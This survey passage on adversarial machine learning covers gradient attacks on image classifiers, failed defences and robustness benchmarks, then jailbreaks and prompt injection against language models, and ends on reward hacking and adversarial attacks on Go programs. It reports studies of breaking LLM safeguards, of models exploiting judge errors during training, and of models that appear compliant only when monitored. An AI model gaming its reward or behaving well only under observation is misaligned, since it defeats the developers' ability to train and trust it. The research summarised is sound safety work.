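# Adversarial machine learning research and its relation to AI safety

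## What is adversarial machine learning, and how do its basic attack and defence work?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an opponent can make a machine-learning model fail, by choosing its inputs or tampering with its training data, and how to build models that withstand these attacks. It began in computer security, with spam filters and malware detectors. It became a large field after 2013, when researchers found that they could make a neural network label photographs of other things as ostriches, using changes too slight for anyone to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and mid-2024. Much of the recent work is about language models.

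Ordinary testing measures a model's average behaviour. Developers run the model on inputs like those expected in use and count its mistakes. Adversarial testing examines the model's worst-case behaviour, which is what it does on the least favourable input. The two can differ greatly. A classifier can label 99% of test images correctly even though almost every one of those images can be changed very slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong.

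An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered or chosen so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The *perturbation* is the change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial one. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, sets out the usual choices. The attacker may want one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. In a *white-box attack* the attacker can read the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, while in a *black-box attack* the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Some attackers can corrupt the training data (*poisoning*), while others can only change the inputs to a finished model (*evasion*). For images, researchers usually limit the perturbation with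 an *ℓ∞ bound*, ε, which allows every pixel value to change at once, but none by more than ε. The bound is a crude stand-in for whether a person would notice the change, and critics object that few real attackers face such a limit.

With language models the attacker writes text instead of adjusting pixels. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, in order to take over its behaviour. The person behind a jailbreak is normally the model's own user, whereas in prompt injection the user is often the victim. (Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly and call the hidden kind "indirect".)

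### From spam filters to photographs

The first adversarial examples were emails edited to get past spam filters. A linear spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is too high. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer can defeat such a filter and keep the message readable by misspelling the words with the highest weights and adding some words typical of legitimate mail.

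Many people then hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to fool. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, and that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. But Šrndić and Laskov had in effect designed that strategy for linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, the date of the online copy) describes an attack built for nonlinear classifiers, which a team that included Šrndić and Laskov developed the same year as the test. The attack computes the gradient of the detector's score, the rate at which the score changes as each feature of the file changes. It then changes the file in small steps that lower the score, staying within a fixed distance of the original. An attacker who cannot see the detector can train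 a substitute on similar files and attack that instead. PDF malware detectors proved easy to evade this way, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear detectors like their own were vulnerable. Researchers now call this an *adaptive attack*, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at nearly the same method while studying what image networks had learned, rather than security. They searched for the smallest change that would give an image a different label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli they had expected to see the background or the object's shape change. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a near-identical image that the network got wrong. Random noise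 was far less effective. A classifier still got about half of the handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while a tailored distortion roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

Images made to fool one network also fooled others, an effect called *transfer*. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, into halves and trained networks on each. Digits altered to fool one network caused 26.2% error in a network with a different architecture trained on the same half, but only 5.9% in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of the same strength caused 2–3% error. When the researchers enlarged the perturbation by about two thirds, the transfer errors rose to 98% and 43%, while noise still caused under 3%. Transfer is therefore partial and depends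 heavily on the size of the change. Because of transfer, keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection.

### The linear account and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered finely through the space of images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which is that even a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has many inputs.

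Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Let the weight vector w have n entries of average magnitude m, and let the attacker change each input by at most ε. The most effective perturbation is ε·sign(w), which raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Every change then increases the output, for a total increase of εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays fixed.

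A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 input values. If m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the aligned perturbation adds 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, to the output. In the network that Goodfellow and colleagues used for their best-known demonstration, this ε corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. If every input value instead changes by the same amount but with random signs, and all the weights have size m, most of the contributions cancel and the output typically changes by only about εm√n, or 0.03. The aligned perturbation's effect is larger by a factor of √n, here nearly 400. This is why a network can withstand random noise and still fail on a much weaker perturbation designed by an attacker.

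Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. An attacker can therefore treat the network as linear around a given image and take one step. The quantity to push up is the loss L, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y, and that training tries to push down. With θ for the network's weights and x for the image, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) is:

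x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases, and FGSM keeps only the signs of these rates. It needs one gradient computation per image, whereas the method of Szegedy and colleagues needed a compute-intensive search for each one.

On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily, since each pixel is essentially ink or no ink. FGSM was also fast enough to make a defence practical. This defence, *adversarial training*, trains a model on attacks made against its current version. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on freshly attacked ones, and the error on attacked digits fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely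 helped, leaving errors of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the experiment. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

The linear account may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task all learn roughly the same linear classifier, shifting an input in a direction that fools one will fool the others. In one test, when a plain linear classifier and a deep network both misread an attacked digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When a much less linear kind of network replaced the linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%.

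Later measurements contradicted the linear account, taken literally. Many modern networks are exactly piecewise linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed every linear piece along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. Under the linear account, both ends should lie on the same piece or on pieces with similar slopes. The line crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did, and the gradient along it differed from the gradient at the original image by over 250% on average. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that the account does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps work better than attacks that take one large step.

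There are several competing explanations for why adversarial examples exist. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but are brittle and meaningless to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Salvatore and colleagues give a geometric explanation. They find that the set of small images a standard network confidently classifies as "cat" extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of one class, so every image lies close to every class. The two more recent papers both say that the field has no consensus.

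### Adversarial training as a contest

FGSM gave the field a cheap attack and a cheap defence, but a network trained against one simple attack may have learned to resist only that attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started by writing down what a robust network would have to achieve:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

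Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, in this case those within an ℓ∞ bound, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing weights θ that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the network.

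For the inner problem they used *projected gradient descent* (PGD), the many-step version of FGSM:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the bound.
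2. Run PGD on each against the current weights (40 steps for MNIST, 7 for the harder set below).
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, keeping the correct labels.
4. Go on to the next batch, attacking the new weights.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the local maxima it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

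"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM produces perturbations similar to those PGD finds, so the linear approximation is a rough guide over short distances. It fails for large ε, where networks trained on FGSM images showed no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

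The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks against an attacker who can read the weights, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes).

| Attack | MNIST (ε = 0.3 on a 0–1 scale) | CIFAR-10 (ε = 8 on a 0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as used in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, strongest version tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

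Without adversarial training, the MNIST network scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM, so the training greatly improved robustness. The CIFAR-10 result was more mixed. Ordinary training gave 95.2% on clean photographs, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and the attacker could still fool the network on more than half the images. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory" but thought that secure networks were within reach. Later networks have improved on these 2017 figures.

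*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The last three rows of the table use the same MNIST network and the same bound, yet robust accuracy drops from 95.6% to 89.3% as the attacker searches harder. Each figure shows only that a particular search failed to find a bad perturbation for that share of inputs. A better search might succeed, so, as Salvatore and colleagues note, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues accepted that PGD might have missed isolated higher peaks. The PDF detector that had looked almost immune in 2013 is an early example of a defence that a better attack defeated, and many other defences have since failed in the same way.

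A *certified defence* closes this gap by proving mathematically that no perturbation of a given input within a stated bound can change the model's answer. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of the input. Vassilev and colleagues note that it typically certifies only some of the test inputs and that it lowers accuracy.

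## Can models be made robust against attack?

The evidence so far suggests that models can be made partly robust. Image classifiers resist attack far better than they did in 2017, but when the attacker can read the weights, the best one still misclassifies about a quarter of the images in a standard test. For language models, researchers lack a dependable way to measure robustness, and they disagree about whether the field has made any progress.

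### How published defences failed

Many defences did well in their designers' own tests but failed when other people attacked them. An early case was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs. It seemed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the distilled network's internal scores were so large that the probabilities computed from them rounded to 0 or 1. Small changes to a pixel then made no measurable difference to the loss, so the gradient came out as zero and the attacks that relied on it failed. Misclassified images still existed close to the originals, and Carlini and Wagner's attack found them every time by using the gradient of the scores before they were converted to probabilities.

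Some defences hide the gradients that attackers use, usually without their designers intending it, but leave the model's errors in place. Rounding pixel values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, randomly resizing the image changes the gradient on every run, and a very long chain of computation can shrink the gradient to nothing. An attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth function when computing the gradient, or average the gradient over many random runs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

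They also listed signs that a test is flawed, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or an attacker who cannot see the weights doing better than one who can. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should reduce accuracy to zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is flawed.

Researchers began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but defences tested this way could still fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 defences they examined, though most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The team chose defences that were instructive, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. No single attack worked on all 13, and the designers had often built an elaborate attack that missed the weak point of their own defence.

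Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind and now at Anthropic, demonstrated a starker case around 2024 in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. The defence he examined had appeared that year at a top security conference, and its classifier scored 92% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a subset of the photographs, accuracy rose to 100%, which meant the attack was broken, since an attack should lower accuracy. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 5%.

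He was worried because flaws in image classifiers should be comparatively easy to find. Anyone who can train a classifier can attack it with the same mathematics, by following a gradient, a method that can't find all the bugs in an ordinary program. Yet after some 9,000 papers, reviewers at a leading venue had still accepted a defence that failed this check.

### How robust the best image classifiers are

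RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same attack, AutoAttack, on every model so that it doesn't have to rely on designers' own tests. AutoAttack combines four methods and needs no tuning. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaderboard's records as of July 2026 and compares them with the results of models trained without any defence. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

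| Test set | ε (0–255 scale) | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best clean accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, that is a gain of about 30 points over the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, and it was measured against a tougher attack. Most of the gain came early. Carlini said in his talk that if progress had continued in the straight line it seemed to follow up to 2020, it would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke, but it had flattened out. All three records in the table date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer model. Researchers may be stuck, or they may have moved on to language models.

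In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how far extra computing power could improve robustness. They trained classifiers of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The curves predict that robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes current training methods.

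They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would score only about 90% on the full attacked test set. In the other 10% of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Attacks on a robust network tend to alter things that people also notice. A perfect score at this ε is therefore not a sensible target, and the best classifier, though 25 points short of perfect, is perhaps only 15 points short of human performance. The human study was small, so the 90% figure is rough.

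### Rival explanations of the difficulty

One explanation is that robustness and accuracy pull against each other. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for an artificial task. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. It has one sturdy feature that equals y with probability p, and a large number of weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Any one weak feature says almost nothing about the label, but their average gives it away almost perfectly, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on them. Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 2η. That moves the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and together they now indicate the wrong label. The sturdy feature barely moves. The theorem states that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust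 accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that uses only the robust feature is 95% accurate in both cases.

The proof holds for data built in this way, and nobody has shown that photographs are like that. In practice, robust models do tend to have lower clean accuracy. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. But the loss varied a lot, and two robust models slightly outscored their ordinary counterparts. The average gap could come from an unavoidable trade-off or from training methods that can still be improved.

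The weak features in this proof are a simple version of the predictive but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues blame for adversarial examples. For their main evidence, they slightly altered training photographs so that a network classified, say, a dog as a cat, labelled the results "cat", and trained a new network on only these images. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Yet in one version of the experiment, the new network classified 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10%. The faint patterns that the attack added must therefore carry real information about the classes. The experiment cannot show whether they account for all adversarial examples.

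Salvatore and colleagues, whose geometric account blames the huge sets of images that a network confidently assigns to each class, call the mismatch with human vision "exponential misalignment". To measure one of these sets they start from random noise, adjust it until the network is more than 90% confident of the class, and repeat this many times. They then find the variance λ of the resulting images along each independent direction and compute an effective dimension:

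d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The measure d equals 1 if the images vary in only one direction, and equals the number of input values if they vary equally in all directions. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, d fell as robust accuracy rose, from about 3,060 for an undefended network to about 250 for the most robust. For real photographs of one class, d is about 10 (a second measure gives about 20). For a few classes in the most robust networks, images produced from noise began to look like horses or dogs.

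The link between dimension and vulnerability rests on a derivation for a toy case, where the set is an ellipsoid placed at random among all possible images. If images have D input values and the ellipsoid has dimension d and typical radius R, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance, which is the average squared gap between two random pixel values. For images of CIFAR-10 size, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid extends into more directions. The sets inside real networks are not ellipsoids, and the evidence from the 18 networks is a correlation, so adversarial training could be lowering the dimension and raising robustness independently. Salvatore and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that nobody can solve adversarial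 examples without bringing the dimension down to the human level, is still a hypothesis.

Even if matching human perception is necessary for robustness, becoming more robust does not guarantee a match. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by two robust ImageNet classifiers from a set of four. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but the scores of two classifiers that always disagree must average 50% in this test. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

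All of these accounts concern trained networks or the data they learn from. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, find the weakness before training begins. They study convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with random weights and a yes-or-no output given by the sign of a number. The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability:

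- The output is no larger than some constant a.
- The gradient at the starting image has length at least C.
- Within a distance 2a/C of that image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Following the gradient downhill (or uphill, if the output is negative) for a distance 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. A refined argument shows that a single gradient step is enough. For typical images, the distance is about a constant times the image's length divided by √n, where n is the number of input values. In general, essentially no smaller change would flip the sign.

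This resembles the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, but it is proved for a nonlinear network. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on how fast they widen, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU. It also applies to perturbations measured by total distance rather than by an ℓ∞ bound. Most importantly, it covers only untrained networks. It suggests that convolutional networks start out fragile and that training has to remove the fragility, but it doesn't establish how far training can do so.

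### Are language models making the problem harder?

In February 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move to language models had made a bad situation worse. The version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

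Their first complaint is that the problems are harder to define. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes and the perturbation stays within ε, whereas an attack on a language model succeeds if the output is "harmful", which has no formal definition. The input has no natural bound either, since the model should refuse to help with a bomb however the user phrases the request. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. And if any input that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, so does asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the user has typed in.

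The problems are also harder to solve. An attacker can follow a gradient to alter an image because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Words cannot be changed this gradually, and "harmfulness" has no gradient. When Rando and colleagues wrote, skilled people still found better jailbreaks than algorithms did. Defenders therefore had no strong automatic attack to train against and trained mostly on known attacks. Certified defences are out of reach because there is no defined bound on the attacker's changes within which to guarantee robustness.

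This makes defences harder to evaluate. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and attacks can fool the judge as well. A defence that blocks whatever the judge would flag automatically gets a perfect score, and a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Companies also change their models without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a month later. Defences against prompt injection are a little easier to evaluate, because a tester can check, for example, whether the model sent an email it should not have sent.

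Rando and colleagues answer four objections:

- **The field has finally taken on real problems, which were always going to be hard.** They partly accept this. They ask papers to state whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance understanding, and they want work of the second kind to use small, well-defined problems.
- **Jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks.** A classifier must still recognise guacamole while never calling a cat guacamole, whereas a language model need only never explain how to make a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts, which makes "never" hard to define or test.
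- **Several layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough.** They agree that layers protect users, but complex and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test, and in other areas of security that has led to serious breaches.
- **Newer models are already harder to attack.** This may be true of average behaviour, they say, while worst-case behaviour has hardly improved.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, someone asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images. He thought it might, because a prompt contains far fewer adjustable values than an image. But he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he did not think anyone could do that for a language model.

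The most direct evidence for the pessimists is *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automatic ones. Attackers who adapted to each defence and used substantial resources beat all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time. Earlier defences for image models had failed in the same way. The study does not establish what resources such an attack would need against a company's complete system, with its filters, monitoring and account bans.

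The optimists' best argument concerns how much effort an attack takes. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society set out shared research priorities. They concluded that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their safeguards, but that experts and algorithms can still get past them consistently. They cited a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. The two findings are compatible. Rando and colleagues ask whether any attack works, while a company deciding whether to release a model also cares how many people could carry one out.

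In one large, recent automated test, a panel of three other models rechecked every apparent success. The strongest attack obtained forbidden output for 11.5% of the harmful goals from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and for under 10% from Claude Fable 5. Fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. These were general-purpose attacks, so the figures are a lower limit on what a specialist could achieve. The software developer Simon Willison reported on his blog in June 2026 that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works across forbidden topics, for its Claude Mythos model. According to Willison (2026), one jailbreak had prompted a US government response, and Anthropic described it as potentially "narrow, non-universal".

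AI systems may also supply the strong automatic attacker that the field has lacked. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences for image classifiers unaided. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those from real research papers, whose code is much messier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke more of the real defences (30%, compared with 13% for Sonnet).

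Those scores are for 2025 models, and by March 2026 agents were inventing attacks as well as applying them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and improved algorithms for attacking language models. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods on jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, and also worked on models and tasks they were not developed for. This result does not update the 37%, because attacking language models is a different task from breaking image defences. But it weakens one part of Rando and colleagues' case, because a researcher can now test a new defence against a strong adaptive attack without hiring experts. *Claudini* proposes making this the minimum test for any new defence. However, the agents' attacks need access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot run them directly on the closed commercial systems that most people use.

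## Does making models robust reduce the risks that AI safety is about?

AI safety researchers worry about people who use AI to cause serious harm, and about *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Robustness might help with both. Refusals that hold under attack could keep people from getting dangerous help. Robust judges could stop a model from learning to exploit errors in the scores used to train it. Searching for worst-case inputs might expose rare misaligned behaviour before it does damage. The evidence for the argument about judges is fairly good, but an early test of the worst-case search fell well short of its aim.

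### Refusals and misuse

A model's refusal to help with weapons only stops people who can't find a jailbreak. Critics reply that the bomb-making advice from jailbroken models is too naive to be useful. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) argues that developers should learn to secure refusals anyway, because the possible harm will grow as models become more capable. It adds that an attacker who knows how to cause a failure can make it happen every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million uses.

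This argument is sound but incomplete, because robust refusals only help if the attacker has no easier route. Someone who can download a comparable model's weights can retrain that model to stop refusing.

Robust refusals also reveal little about a model's own goals. A jailbreak test measures whether an outsider can push a model away from its trained behaviour, but a misaligned model would do harm without an attacker. It could refuse every dangerous request and still pursue an unintended goal while carrying out the requests it accepts. A successful jailbreak also doesn't show that alignment training failed entirely. Qi and colleagues point out that this training reduces accidental harm even in models that are easy to jailbreak.

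### Judges that training can exploit

Robustness is connected to misalignment because developers often train a model using a second model to score its answers, where no simple rule can mark them right or wrong. A *reward model*, for instance, learns which answers people prefer from comparisons they have made. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, training will push the main model towards those too, which is called *reward hacking*. Training exploits the reward model's errors much as an attacker exploits a classifier's, but this can happen without anyone intending it.

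*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. It argues that most alignment proposals rely on helpers and fail if the main system exploits a helper's errors. It also gives subjective ratings of the main system's ability and incentive to do this under several proposals.

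| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI helps people judge work too hard for them alone) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification (a model consults copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the result) | High | Low | Medium |
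| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning is the most exposed to the helper's errors because it trains the main system to get a high score from the helper. Imitation learning only trains the main system to match demonstrations, so it doesn't reward outputs that the helper would overrate, but it limits performance to about human level. Auditing tools give no training signal, but repeated audits can still select for models that pass them. A laboratory is unlikely to scrap an expensive model because it failed one check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, and each retry gives a bad model another chance to pass.

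Recent experiments show the process at work in small models. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model on maths problems with a judge model as the only source of reward. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. In 12 of 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit such an error. To predict which error training would find first, Lyu and colleagues computed each pattern's exposure:

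exposure = N · p · f

Here N is the number of answers per training step (256), p is the share of the model's answers that use the pattern, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. If 2% of the answers are a lone "{" and the judge accepts it on 63% of problems, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.63, or about 3.2 rewarded answers per step. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12 runs, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

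A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% in only one of three. A third judge, which accepted each test string on at most 0.4% of problems, was never exploited. This supports the case for robust judges. A large caveat is that the researchers planted these patterns in an earlier stage of training, because the untouched model almost never produced them (19 times in 174,760 answers). Control runs without planting showed no exploitation.

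*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports reward hacking in more ordinary training. A model trained on school maths against a small judge began adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while the model's real accuracy peaked early. Two changes to the training prevented the worst of this without improving the judge: a penalty for moving far from the original model, and a penalty on large gradients. With the gradient penalty, training against a weaker judge worked as well as training against a stronger judge without the penalty. Making judges robust is therefore one of several ways to reduce reward hacking.

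Stray brackets are hardly dangerous in themselves, but learning to exploit a reward may lead to worse behaviour. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to exploit one reward could go on to more strategic misbehaviour, such as appearing compliant only when monitored. The 2026 paper proposes using adversarial training to improve how outputs are evaluated. One model searches for outputs that a fixed reward model overrates, a second learns to detect them, and the second model's assessment controls how much reward the main model gets.

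Forecasts of how long judges will remain exploitable are guesses. In 2023 FAR.AI gave a 20% probability that researchers solve robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society), 45% that they solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never do. "Solved" means only that nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, so smaller losses could continue. The 45% rests on the expectation that money would flow into the problem once much of the economy depended on AI, and that AI would do some of the research. FAR.AI compares this to cryptography, where codebreakers kept winning for decades until designers produced ciphers that have held. The 35% reflects the possibility that attack and defence keep improving together. The last two figures imply an 80% chance that helpers are still exploitable when transformative AI arrives, which is when people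 would most need them.

### Superhuman Go programs and the hope that capability is enough

If models became robust simply by getting better, the problem of exploitable judges would fade. Go was a favourable test of this hope because Go programs are built to withstand an opponent and the best ones play far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They could run its network on any position but could not read its weights. They trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves.

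The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers blocked this with a fixed rule, the same training method produced a second adversary that exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo and not by playing well. Human experts also learned to use the ring strategy.

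Later attempts to repair the flaw did only partly better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on known ring positions.** KataGo's developer added these to its training games, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Further training of that adversary, at 8% of the defence's compute, raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. Another adversary found an unrelated blunder in which KataGo gives away two stones, and won 91% of games.
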